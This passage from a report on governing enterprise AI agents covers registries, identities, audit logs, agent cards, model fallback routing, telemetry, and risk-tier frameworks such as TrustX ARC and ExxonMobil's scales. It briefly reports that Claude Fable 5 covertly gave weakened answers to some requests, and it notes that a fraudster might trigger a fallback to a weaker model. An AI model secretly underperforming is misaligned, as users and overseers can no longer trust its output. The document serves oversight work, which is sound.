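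Microsoft Digital checks the registry's entries for accuracy and raises discrepancies with the product teams whose platforms supplied the data. The automatically filled fields are therefore not reliable enough to go unchecked, even though Microsoft owns both the registry and most of the platforms that feed it.

Redmond Channel Partner doesn't say how many ownerless or duplicate agents Microsoft found, or how many it fixed. The figure of 58,000 users shows that staff can quickly look up usage in the registry, but not whether the registry has prevented any harm. Microsoft also sells the product, and describes its own way of working with it as unfinished. Garima Tiwari, who manages this internal programme, said the hardest part was getting IT, security, identity and business teams to look at the same information every week and make decisions together. She said she had expected it to be the technology.

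### Agents elsewhere

Agents built outside Microsoft's tools are harder to add to the registry. A company has to onboard its custom agents itself, but it can set up a connection that copies agents from some outside platforms. In May this feature was in preview for Amazon's and Google's clouds. By June it also covered Salesforce and Databricks, but an administrator had to start each sync manually, so a new agent would be missing from the registry until the next sync. Scheduled syncs were planned but not yet available.

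Microsoft expanded the feature in November, when it began automatically giving agents on connected platforms their own Entra identities. This matters more than listing more agents would, because a company can apply access rules to an identity and revoke its access. Support for Anthropic, OpenAI, SAP, ServiceNow and others is due to be complete in December. The feature is still in preview, and what an administrator can see or do varies by platform.

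Agents on employees' own computers are harder to register. A developer can install a coding agent in a few minutes, and it may read files and run commands without using any service that reports to the registry. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026) cites a company finding that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work.

Agent 365 looks for such agents through Microsoft's security and device-management software. In May it could recognise one kind, OpenClaw, on Windows. By October it could recognise 60, including Claude Code and Codex, with macOS support in preview, according to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026). The method presumably misses agents on a home laptop that the company doesn't manage, and a script an employee wrote last week may not match any of the 60 kinds. The scan can show that Claude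 Code is running on a certain machine, but to register it, somebody still has to decide what it is for and who answers for it.

### Agents in the activity logs

As of June 2026, the actions of a registered agent with its own identity were not easy to trace. According to Microsoft, Entra's audit logs did not separate agents from other identities by default. They showed an action by an agent's main identity as the action of a service principal, Entra's term for an application's identity, and an action by an agent's user account as that of a user. The activity logs for Microsoft Graph had the same problem.

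Suppose someone changes a setting on the shop's customer database overnight and the audit log names a user in customer support. An investigator can find out whether that user is a person or an agent, but only by looking up the logged ID in Microsoft Graph or matching the entry against the sign-in logs. An investigator who doesn't suspect an agent has no reason to do this. An alert for "any agent that changes customer records" also needs the lookup built in.

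It is unclear whether Microsoft has fixed this since June. In its November announcement, the company promises that Entra identities will help staff "tell agents apart from people in a shared identity inventory". But the problem was with the records of what those identities did, and an inventory lists only which identities exist.

### How Microsoft decides what an agent may do

Neither the listed registry fields nor Entra's access rules include an autonomy level. Microsoft's documentation distinguishes agents with delegated access, which act on behalf of a user, from agents with their own access, and its Conditional Access template for "autonomous agents" is for agents with no user context. "Autonomous" here refers to whose permissions an agent uses, not how closely people supervise it. Either kind of agent can run unattended or stop for approval at every step; a delegated agent could, for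 example, work through an employee's inbox all night with nobody watching. In May, Conditional Access was generally available for delegated agents but still in preview for agents with their own access, which are more likely to run unattended.

Access to tools depends mainly on lists of allowed and blocked tools. In Agent 365, an administrator can allow or block a tool for the whole company. In Copilot Studio, the list applies to the environment in which someone builds the agent. Administrators can approve certain connectors and actions there and block everything else, so an agent can't use an unapproved connector even if its permissions grow. An employee's personal development environment might allow very little and a production environment more. Moving an agent to production would then give it more tools, but this reflects the company's trust in the environment, and the agent may need just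 as much approval as before.

Microsoft (2026) advises using separate roles or tools for reading and writing, and requiring extra approval for high-impact steps such as deletions, exports and privilege changes. Human approval therefore depends on the action, not on an overall tier for the agent. The refund agent could read orders freely but would need approval before deleting one.

The closest thing to a tier is a set of controls that *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) announced in October. Each agent gets a risk score that changes as it works. If its behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended, the score rises and its access shrinks. According to Digital Matters, the system can remove write access while leaving read access, narrow the data and networks the agent can reach, end temporary access early, require a person to approve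 higher-impact actions, and finally shut the agent down. A companion feature grants access for one task at a time. The controls were in private preview in October, and the risk score moved to a wider preview in November.

These steps resemble a ladder of tiers, but only some concern autonomy. On the scale from Feng and colleagues, requiring approval could move the refund agent from observer (level 5) to approver (level 4). Removing its write access reduces its agency, because it can no longer pay anyone, but doesn't change its autonomy. The score also responds to evidence of trouble, whereas an autonomy tier sets a limit beforehand. A new agent with no history could have a low score and broad access on its first day, so it might issue a bad refund before there was any evidence to raise the score.

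A company that wants real tiers can build a basic version with Entra's existing features, which let administrators attach custom attributes to agents and write Conditional Access rules based on them. The shop could create an attribute called "autonomy tier", set it to 3 for refund-agent-07, and block every agent below tier 4 from the payment system. Agents have some barrier to promoting themselves, because Microsoft's preview documentation listed the permission to reassign these attributes among the high-risk permissions blocked for agents.

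The shop would have to define the tiers itself and decide who may change them. The rule would also be too coarse to enforce the $100 ceiling. It would control access to the payment system but treat a $45 refund the same as a $450 one, so the shop would still need to check each call.

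## Two fuller card designs: Credo AI and AGENT-O

Two research papers from 2026 propose agent cards designed for governance from the start. The April paper comes from Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and its card focuses on what an agent can access and who is responsible for it. The August paper comes from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Its card gives much more detail about the agent's models, which is the information Microsoft's registry most lacks.

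### What governance staff asked for

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten governance practitioners and other experts at companies that are adding agents quickly, and surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance decisions. The interviewees said employees without technical training were creating thousands of agents, much faster than anyone could check them.

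They worried about chains of agents, in which a company's agent asks a supplier's agent for help and that agent passes data to a fourth or fifth party that nobody authorised. They also worried about agents that inherit the access of whoever built them, and about agents with no clear owner to shut them down. The lack of a clear owner worried them most for agents that can write to a system, because some damage is permanent. One interviewee wanted a person to validate any change an agent makes to machinery settings.

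In the survey, 80.2% of the executives rated automatic blocking of agents that violate policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% rated audit trails the same way. Elsayed and Jones report only that 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical. That figure leaves out those who answered "critical", so it doesn't show that executives care less about oversight than about blocking. Executives could also rate a safeguard as critical without giving anything up, and Elsayed and Jones don't explain how they found their respondents.

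Both authors work for Credo AI, which benefits from demand for registries and automatic blocking. They thank the company's governance experts for their insights, so some of the ten interviewees may be colleagues.

The card's fields come from the interviews, so the large survey is not evidence for them. Elsayed and Jones compare the card to a nutrition label. The card lists the agent's owner or deployer, its developer, a risk assessment, the tools and other agents it interacts with, its inputs and outputs, its direct abilities, its expected behaviour, its autonomy level and evidence of least privilege. The example autonomy levels are task-level, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. "Semi-autonomous" would probably cover at least three of the five levels from Feng and colleagues, so a company would need a finer scale to decide which tools an agent may use.

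The field for tools and other agents covers only direct connections. The refund agent's card would list the courier's agent, but not a translation service that the courier's agent calls. One interviewee wanted to see second- and third-degree connections too, and Elsayed and Jones propose a separate dependency graph for this. Such a graph would work best inside one company. A2A is designed to hide an agent's tools from its callers, so the shop's graph would probably end at the courier's agent.

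### How an agent passes on its creator's access

An interviewee in healthcare explained permission inheritance with patient records. Suppose a doctor who is allowed to read protected health information (PHI) builds an agent that runs under her account. She shares it with a colleague in billing who has no access to those records. When he asks the agent for a patient's history, the records system allows the request because it comes from the doctor's account. The agent then gives him the history, or as the interviewee put it, "now I get access to the PHI by using that agent."

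Every check in this story works as designed, but the records system cannot detect that someone else asked the question. Another agent with low clearance could get the records the same way, and an attacker who took over the doctor's agent would get everything her account can reach.

Giving the agent its own identity and narrower permissions limits what an attacker gains. But if the agent needs patient records for its work, anyone allowed to use the agent can still ask for them. It is safer to release a record only if both the agent and the person asking are allowed to see it. A card therefore needs to record who is allowed to use the agent as well as what the agent can reach.

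This is why practitioners wanted evidence of least privilege and not just a list of permissions. A list shows what access the agent has, but not whether its task requires that access. Elsayed and Jones don't specify what would count as evidence. One option is to compare the permissions an agent holds with those it has used in the past three months, although it might need some permissions only at the end of the tax year. A more direct option is to have a user without clearance ask for a patient's record and confirm that the request fails.

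### AGENT-O and its tests

Li and Tao (2026), in *AGENT-O*, present the Mayo Clinic's design. AGENT-O is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations allowed between them, so that software can search and check the records. It has 252 kinds of things in six modules:

- the running agent and its models
- evaluation
- documentation and provenance
- governance and safety
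- clinical use and health data
- reporting, including who assessed a report and on what evidence

An Agent Card in AGENT-O is a report that describes one agent using these modules. The governance part covers human review, escalation, fallbacks, incidents and overrides, and the clinical part includes uses that the developers rule out. Li and Tao designed the card mainly to improve how scientific papers describe healthcare agents, so it has no rule for granting tools.

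They first tested whether the vocabulary works as software. Their example records passed three sets of validation rules, and twelve queries returned the answers specified in advance. This shows that the design is consistent and can represent the examples its designers chose, but a hospital's real agents might not fit it as well.

They then checked 279 published papers to see how much of the card's information each one supplied. GPT-5.1 labelled each paper's information on five topics as complete, partial or missing, leaving out topics that didn't apply.

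| Topic | Weight | Complete | Partial | Missing | Incomplete (partial or missing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime and architecture | 25% | 40 | 188 | 32 | 84.6% |
| Evaluation | 25% | 204 | 62 | 9 | 25.8% |
| Provenance and reproducibility | 20% | 61 | 189 | 28 | 78.1% |
| Governance and safety | 20% | 48 | 176 | 55 | 82.8% |
| Benchmark process | 10% | 191 | 68 | 13 | 29.8% |

Each topic earned its full weight if complete, half if partial and nothing if missing. The median score was 67.5 out of 100. A paper with the most common label on every topic gets exactly this score: 12.5 for runtime, 25 for evaluation, 10 each for provenance and governance, and 10 for the benchmark process. The typical paper fully explains how its authors tested the agent but only partly explains how the agent runs and who supervises it.

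The 84.6% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because only 32 of the 260 applicable papers (12%) gave no useful information about runtime. Runtime is also a broad topic that includes the agent's workflow, memory, tools, models and intended use, so a paper can easily miss something. The labels have limits too, because Li and Tao checked the model's evidence with software but did not have several people review its judgements. The papers came from two earlier literature reviews and may not be typical of the field.

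### Three entries for one model

AGENT-O splits what most registries would call "the model" into three parts. The role is the job a model does within the agent, such as judging complaints. The specification is a particular version of a model, with its developer, capabilities and limitations. The deployment is the running service that answers the agent's requests, with its provider, region, settings and access time. Each run's record points to a deployment, since that is what the agent used.

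They are separate because each can change without the others. If the shop moves its refund agent to another cloud provider, only the deployment changes. If it also has the same model write emails to customers, it adds a role, and a check of how the model judges complaints doesn't cover the promises in its emails. A card with a single "model" field would look the same after either change.

### What one model name can hide

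When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, two models answered requests under that name. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened each request. If they flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened, and that it affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

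Test results therefore depend on the fallback as well as the named model. Anthropic reports in its system card, a safety document, that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the classifiers redirect the work to Opus 4.8. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lets testers specify the fallback models for a run.

Fable 5 also had a restriction that users couldn't see. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, and agreed to make the restriction visible after researchers protested. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, describe several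 later changes made under the same model name.

| Date in 2026 | What changed for users of Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with visible fallback to Opus 4.8 and some covertly weakened answers |
| 10 June | Anthropic says it will make the covert restriction visible |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends the model for everyone after the US government imposes export controls |
| 1 July | Access returns with a new classifier, which flags more harmless coding requests |
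| 6 August | Anthropic updates the biology classifier on its own services, with other cloud platforms to follow |
| Later | Opus 5 takes over flagged requests on biology and AI development; Opus 4.8 keeps the cybersecurity ones |

The August update shows why the deployment needs its own entry. For a while, a company that used Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud presumably had a different biology classifier from one that got it directly from Anthropic, though each could truthfully list "Claude Fable 5" on its card.

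### Writing down the model route

When a request is flagged, Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically, but developers who build agents on its API have to turn this on, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. Otherwise, the API reports the refusal as a successful response, often with no text. Software that checks only for errors might then close a customer's case without an answer.

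The developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback or list up to three models herself, in order. Anthropic's choice depends on the topic and can change over time, so the agent's card can't reliably record the fallback in advance. If she lists the models herself, she can test each one before the agent uses it. After a switch, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so the fallback may handle the rest of a case after one flagged message.

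Only a classifier's refusal triggers this mechanism. If the main model is overloaded or its server fails, the agent gets an error, so the shop needs a second plan for when the model is unavailable, as Fable 5 was for more than two weeks in June.

The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a complaint about a leaking chemistry set could in principle send a refund case to the weaker model. A fraudster might try to cause the switch if he found the weaker model easier to fool.

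For refund-agent-07, a full entry for the model route might read as follows.

- Role: judges complaints and requests refunds.
- Primary model: Claude Fable 5, called directly from Anthropic.
- Fallback after a refusal: Claude Opus 4.8, which the shop has named itself. An employee must approve any refund while this model is in use.
- Fallback when the model is unavailable: none. Cases go to an employee.
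- Last test: 1 September 2026, on both models.

The shop chose to require approval, though the fallback doesn't make it necessary. It could drop the requirement if Opus 4.8 judged complaints equally well in tests. The test date is there because the shop can't see which version of Anthropic's classifiers is running or keep it from changing. The date at least shows which changes came after the test.

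### Guardrails

An investigator learns very little from a card that only lists "content filter: yes". A useful entry records the check's name and version, who runs it, and whether it inspects the customer's message, the model's answer or the tool call. It also records what happens when the check finds a problem, which might mean blocking the refund or sending it to an employee. Finally, it records whether the refund goes through unchecked or waits if the check itself fails, perhaps because its server doesn't respond. The shop would probably want payments to wait, but might let order lookups continue.

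Staff also need records showing whether the agent's work followed the card. Microsoft's software library for Agent 365 provides a format for these. Each time a guardrail runs, the library can record the agent's identity, the check's name, what it inspected, its decision, a reason and any findings, with a category, severity and score for each finding. The record belongs under the model call or tool call that the check protects, so staff could search for refund payments with no guardrail record and discover that a check on the card never ran. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* describes similar records for its guardrail library, in the OpenTelemetry project's format.

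### Telemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives developers common names for the records their programs produce. Its basic record is a span, which covers one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for an agent's ID, name and version, the conversation's ID, the model the agent requested and the model that responded.

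The conventions have separate names for the requested and responding models, which a route with fallbacks needs. But they recommend recording the responding model and don't require it, so a log can comply fully and still not show that Opus 4.8 handled a case. Recording messages and instructions is opt-in, so by default the shop's log might show a $45 refund without the complaint behind it. Including the complaint would help an investigator but put more of the customer's personal data in the log.

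The conventions aren't final either. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and they had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. A card should therefore state which version of the conventions its logs follow.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that these fields identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it or under what limits. The identity card can supply that information if the log and the registry use the same agent ID. The registry must also keep old versions of each card. If the shop raised the refund ceiling to $500 in October, an auditor looking into a $300 refund from September needs the card as it stood that month.

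Elsayed and Jones's interviewees wanted some of this context in the log itself, including which permissions were active when the agent made a decision. They also valued traces of the agent's reasoning, which are now harder to get from some models. Fable 5 never returns its raw reasoning, only a summary or nothing, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A developer who tries to get around this by adding a "reasoning" field to the refund tool's input may trigger a classifier that blocks the request, with no fallback. She can still ask for a short explanation or a list of the actions the agent took, but these may leave out what drove the decision.

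Finally, the entry needs to include where the records are stored and for how long. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and offers no zero-retention option, so the shop's card should list Anthropic as a second place where customers' complaints are stored. The shop can't rely on that copy for its own investigations. In the opening example, the finance department noticed the strange refunds after six weeks, and by then Anthropic would have deleted the earliest records in almost all cases.

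### Hand-written and generated cards

Elsayed and Jones want governance software to generate cards automatically by reading permissions and technical details from the platforms where agents run and adding results from continuous tests. Credo AI's products could do this kind of work. The paper includes a prototype card but doesn't measure whether generated cards are more accurate.

The argument for it is still fairly strong. A company with thousands of agents can't keep their cards current by hand, and a developer who gives her agent an extra tool may forget to update its card. Li and Tao's results also suggest that people who describe their own agents leave gaps, particularly about supervision. That evidence is indirect, because nobody had given those people a form to fill in. Mandatory fields would produce more answers, but the answers might not be true.

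The weakness of a generated card is that it copies mistakes in the agent's settings, as Microsoft's registry does. If the refund agent was accidentally given access to customers' bank details, the card will list that access, and a reader may assume someone approved it. Software also can't work out from the settings what the agent is for, which uses the shop has ruled out, or who has agreed to be responsible for it.

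So it makes sense for a person to write the approved values and for software to collect the observed ones, with neither overwriting the other. If the approved fallback is Opus 4.8 and the logs show Opus 5, the registry can alert the owner. A card that updated itself would show Opus 5 and hide that nobody had approved the change. AGENT-O can already record who or what made an assessment, the evidence for it and whether a person has verified it. A registry could record the same details for each field on a card.

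This arrangement takes more work than full automation because someone has to respond to the alerts. It also works only for agents whose settings the software can read. If an agent runs on a developer's own laptop, its card may contain only what she chooses to write.

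## Sorting agents into risk tiers: the TrustX ARC framework

A complete card describes an agent, but a company still has to decide how strictly to govern it. A company with thousands of agents can't send every one to an outside auditor, so it needs a way to turn the facts on a card into a risk tier. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes a method, mainly for agents that organisations build themselves.

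All three work for the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that assesses companies' AI systems. They wrote ARC for governance staff, risk officers, developers and regulators, and hope that companies will use it when they buy an agent, review its development or approve its release. (Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, describe an unrelated framework from Singapore with the same acronym.)

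ARC covers seven types of agent: autonomous agents, coding assistants, decision support systems, physical agents such as self-driving cars, knowledge assistants, tool-using agents and transaction agents. The types overlap. The shop's refund agent, for example, calls tools, makes payments and settles complaints, so it fits at least two types and arguably three. Liu and colleagues therefore advise companies to score each agent individually rather than infer its tier from its type.

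### How ARC calculates a tier

The assessor first records the agent's name, ID, industry and region, then checks which of six properties it has: a goal, perception, action, repeated cycles, adaptation to feedback and a stopping condition. This checklist shows how far the system counts as an agent, but it doesn't affect the tier. Next, the assessor picks one of the five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues.

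The core of the method is scoring an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve factors. The last two columns below show the scores for two invented agents at the shop. One answers support employees' questions from the internal returns manual, and the other is refund-agent-07, which is at autonomy level 4.

| Factor | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) | Document agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
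| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | The agent acts and a person can step in | Nobody supervises in real time | 1 | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | One business function | The whole organisation | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Chains in which one error can cause others | Continuous loops without a person | 1 | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Has full authority to execute transactions | 1 | 3 |
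| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Other domains or outside systems | 1 | 3 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The whole organisation or the public | 1 | 3 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that spread | 1 | 2 |
| Control authority | No other agents | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
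| Data sensitivity | Public or harmless | Internal or confidential | Regulated, or the company's most valuable data | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines some | Combines data across sessions or infers new facts | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or outside channels | 1 | 3 |
| **Total (average)** | | | | 14 (1.17) | 25 (2.08) |

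ARC averages the scores of the factors that apply and also keeps the highest single score. The average, the highest score, and the autonomy level determine the tier.

| Tier | Condition | Examples of recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Every factor scores 1 and the average is below 1.5 | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| 2, medium | The highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5; autonomy level 3 or 4 also lifts a borderline agent to this tier | Limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch, closer monitoring |
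| 3, high | Any factor scores 3, or the agent is at autonomy level 5 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly board approval |

The average score cannot separate Tier 1 from Tier 2 under the framework's own rule, although Liu and colleagues say it does. The average can reach 1.5 only if at least one factor scores 2 or 3, and that score already rules out Tier 1. An agent's tier is therefore its highest factor score, unless its autonomy level raises it.

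The autonomy level shouldn't change much either, because autonomy is already one of the twelve factors. An agent at level 5 runs with no real-time oversight, which scores 3 on that factor. An agent at level 3 or 4 takes some actions without a person, so it should score at least 2. The level is mostly a cross-check. If an assessor records level 5 but gives the autonomy factor a 2, one of the entries is wrong, and ARC uses the stricter one.

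After the scoring, the assessor goes through a checklist of further risks, such as handling personal data, processing payments and making credit decisions. These risks can add controls but can't change the tier. A system made up of several agents takes the highest tier among them.

The questionnaire for coding assistants is longer, with 20 capabilities, four deployment models and 20 specific risks, such as hidden instructions in a configuration file. These additions don't change how the tier is calculated. Liu and colleagues expect a simple autocomplete tool to be in Tier 1, but their worked example puts it in Tier 2 because it keeps some memory and may see confidential code.

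### Two agents and one changed input

The document agent only reads, but it is in Tier 2 because it remembers the conversation until the employee closes it and because the manual is internal. Either reason alone would be enough. To move it to Tier 1, the shop would have to remove its memory and restrict it to public documents.

The refund agent is in Tier 3 and scores 3 on four factors. It pays out money, queries the courier's tracking system, deals with the public and sends emails outside the company. An assessor could argue that its $100 ceiling means it lacks "full" authority over transactions and should score 2 on that factor, but the other three scores would keep it in Tier 3.

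Suppose the shop holds every refund for a day so that an employee can cancel it. The delay might prevent a good deal of fraud, but the agent would stay in Tier 3, because reversibility would improve from 2 to 1 and the total would fall only to 24. The agent would also stay in Tier 3 if refunds became impossible to recover, which would raise the total to 26.

The same factor can matter a lot for an agent with lower scores. Suppose the shop lets the document agent correct the manual, which raises its action authority to 2. If the software keeps every old version, the agent can do little lasting damage and stays in Tier 2. But if each edit permanently replaces the old text, reversibility scores 3 and the agent moves to Tier 3, although its average is only 1.42. Turning on version history would return it to Tier 2, and ARC is most useful when the score points to an easy fix like this.

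Other changes produce odd results. If the original, read-only document agent starts remembering from week to week that an employee likes short answers, its persistence score becomes 3. That puts it in Tier 3 with the refund agent, and Liu and colleagues recommend outside validation for agents in that tier.

A single score can change an agent's tier, as the framework's example of a transaction agent shows. The example scores 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises, and is placed in Tier 2. But the framework defines transaction agents as able to carry out financial actions, and full authority to do so scores 3 on its scale. That score would put the example in Tier 3.

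### Averages and highest scores

The scores from 1 to 3 are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not a distance. A blast radius of 3 is worse than a 2, but the scale doesn't show whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues that adding or multiplying such scores therefore has no mathematical basis. A sum or average can also hide a severe risk. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s averages 1.17, the same as the document agent.

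ARC sets a system's tier by its highest score. Liu and colleagues give the example of a decision support system that averages 1.42 but works with regulated medical or financial data. It scores 3 on data sensitivity, so it goes into Tier 3. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists AIIRS, a scale for generative AI tasks that uses the same kind of rule.

This solves the problem of averaging but has others. It still treats a 3 on any factor the same, so long-term memory counts as much as irreversible harm. It also ignores how risks build up across factors. An agent that scores 2 on all twelve factors is in Tier 2, below an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s, though the first could easily be more dangerous.

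The rule also puts very few agents in the lowest tier. Leaving the autonomy level aside, only one of the 531,441 possible sets of twelve scores leads to Tier 1, while 4,095 lead to Tier 2 and the other 99% lead to Tier 3. Real agents aren't spread evenly over these sets, but none of Liu and colleagues' seven examples is in Tier 1 either. Four are in Tier 3 and three are in Tier 2.

Liu and colleagues expect the complaint that ARC is too strict, and mention voice technology in Britain's National Health Service as a high-risk tool that proved valuable. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that early warnings help developers build safeguards that keep a product viable. This is a reasonable argument for flagging each severe risk, but a weaker one for giving every flagged agent the same tier, because a company with 2,000 agents in Tier 3 still has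 to decide which to examine first. It could use the full set of scores to decide the order and treat the tier as a minimum.

### Whether assessors would agree

Liu and colleagues report no validation. They scored seven hypothetical profiles, one for each type of agent, and say the scores reflect typical deployments, not specific systems. They didn't test whether two assessors would give the same agent the same tier, and they name subjective scoring as a main limitation. For example, one assessor could treat the names and addresses of the refund agent's customers as confidential and give a 2, while another could call them regulated, because European data protection law covers them, and give a 3.

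The highest-score rule amplifies some mistakes, because a single score that is too high can put an agent in the wrong tier. Suppose an agent should score 2 on all 12 factors, and an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving each one a 3. If the mistakes are independent, the agent has a 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, chance of ending up in the wrong tier.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a similar scale to score 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on only 60% of the controls, but were within one point on 96.7%. In ARC, a one-point difference on a single factor can change an agent's tier.

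*AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of agents, shows that small disagreements over individual items can change an agent's final level. When paired assessments used different evidence files and different judging panels, they gave the same rating on 84% of the items that both had rated, but the same final level in only 11 of 22 cases. When only the panel differed, the level matched in all eight cases. This suggests that assessors should work from the same evidence, although eight cases is a small sample.

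*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports the best result. Eight people rated threats to a payment protocol after two practice examples, and their ratings led to the same severity band as the original assessor's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). People using ARC might agree as often after some training, but nobody can know until several people score the same agents independently.

Since June 2026, the Responsible AI Institute has also offered an open registry built on the twelve factors. According to its *TrustX for Finance* (2026), U.S. Bank and NatWest are contributing real cases to a related working group. Their involvement shows demand for a common method, but not that the method gives consistent results.

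### The temptation to score low

A developer who wants to avoid an outside audit has a reason to score her agent low. Liu and colleagues provide detailed scales and guidance to limit honest differences of interpretation, but no safeguard against deliberately low scores. The developer of the agent that permanently overwrites the manual could avoid the audit by changing just one score, describing the agent's edits as partly reversible.

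The Institute's broader answer is independent checking. Its *From AI Ambition to AI Assurance* contrasts companies' self-assessments with the Institute's own service, which confirms that controls exist and issues badges. In November the Institute launched a laboratory to test the controls on autonomous agents (Responsible AI Institute, 2026). An outside check would make it harder for companies to score their agents low, but the Institute has an interest too, because ARC recommends outside validation for Tier 3 and puts many agents in that tier.

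A company can check some of the scores against its own records. The gateway's tool grants show whether an agent can make payments and which systems it reaches, and the agent's settings show whether it keeps long-term memory. If the developer enters 1 for action authority and the gateway lists a refund tool, the registry can reject the score. Blast radius and decision scope still require judgement, preferably from someone with no stake in launching the agent.

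### The EU's classes

The EU's AI Act classes systems mainly by their use, so its results can differ sharply from ARC's. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products that need an outside assessment. It is also generally high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment and credit scoring. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) compares two agents with the same architecture. One screens CVs and is high-risk, while the other summarises meeting notes and only has to meet transparency rules. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* says that under draft guidelines from May 2026, human involvement doesn't affect the class, whereas in ARC less supervision can raise the tier. The refund agent is in ARC's Tier 3 but is probably not high-risk under the Act. Under the Act, too, providers assess their own systems, but public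 authorities supervise them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them. The rules for the listed uses apply from December 2027.

### Tools and the tier

An agent's tools largely determine its ARC scores, and therefore its tier. ARC doesn't specify which tools an agent in each tier may use. If the shop decided that only agents in Tier 2 or below could have full authority to pay refunds, no agent would qualify, because that authority itself scores 3.

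The shop could instead use ARC to check an agent before granting it a new tool. If a developer asks for a payment tool for the document agent, someone rescores the agent as if it already had the tool. The gateway then refuses the grant until the controls for the new tier are in place. This fits Liu and colleagues' advice to reassess an agent whenever its abilities, tools or setting change. The Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* recommends deciding in advance which changes require a reassessment, before anyone is under pressure to argue that nothing important has changed.

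Such a check would still miss changes in behaviour. ARC scores an agent's abilities and setting at one moment. It leaves out past conduct, unlike designs in which agents earn higher tiers. If refund-agent-07 began approving twice as many false claims after a model update, all twelve of its scores could stay the same.

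## Capability and permission at ExxonMobil

ARC derives one tier from twelve scores, some of which describe what an agent can do and others how closely people supervise it. In July 2026 the oil company ExxonMobil published a framework that rates the two separately. Each system gets a capability level from C1 to C5 for what it can do, and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5 for what the company lets it do. ExxonMobil also described two systems it runs under this framework, each one level below the highest autonomy its capability would permit.

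Feng and colleagues had already argued that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. ExxonMobil gives that decision to the organisation that uses the agent, and adds it to its existing AI project reviews. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), which draws on workshops and interviews, reports that organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be authorised to do.

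Other scales still merge capability and permission. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a classification of agents for factories, has five capability levels, and the fourth is "cross-process autonomous agents". A factory using that scale would have no level for an agent that can coordinate a whole production line but must ask before it changes anything.

### Two scales and a ceiling

| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what the company permits |
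|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run one model, such as a statistical market forecast | Reactive execution: carry out a task on request |
| 2 | Combine that forecast with other information and reason about it, with limited planning and action | Decision support: advise, while people act |
| 3 | Handle a set task, such as "analyze this dataset", by writing and running code and interpreting the results | Supervised action: act while a person watches and approves consequential steps |
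| 4 | Plan and complete an open-ended job, such as a market analysis report | Goal-directed autonomy: complete open-ended jobs without supervision |
| 5 | Work independently for long periods, monitoring itself and adapting | Delegated operational authority |

The assessor rates capability first, and this sets a ceiling on autonomy, so a C4 system may run at A4 at most. The assessor then considers how much harm the system could do, whether people could reverse its actions, who would be accountable, and whether the organisation is ready to supervise it, and uses the answers to decide how far below the ceiling the system should run, if at all. Unlike ARC's tiers, which are calculated, the result depends on the assessor's judgement.

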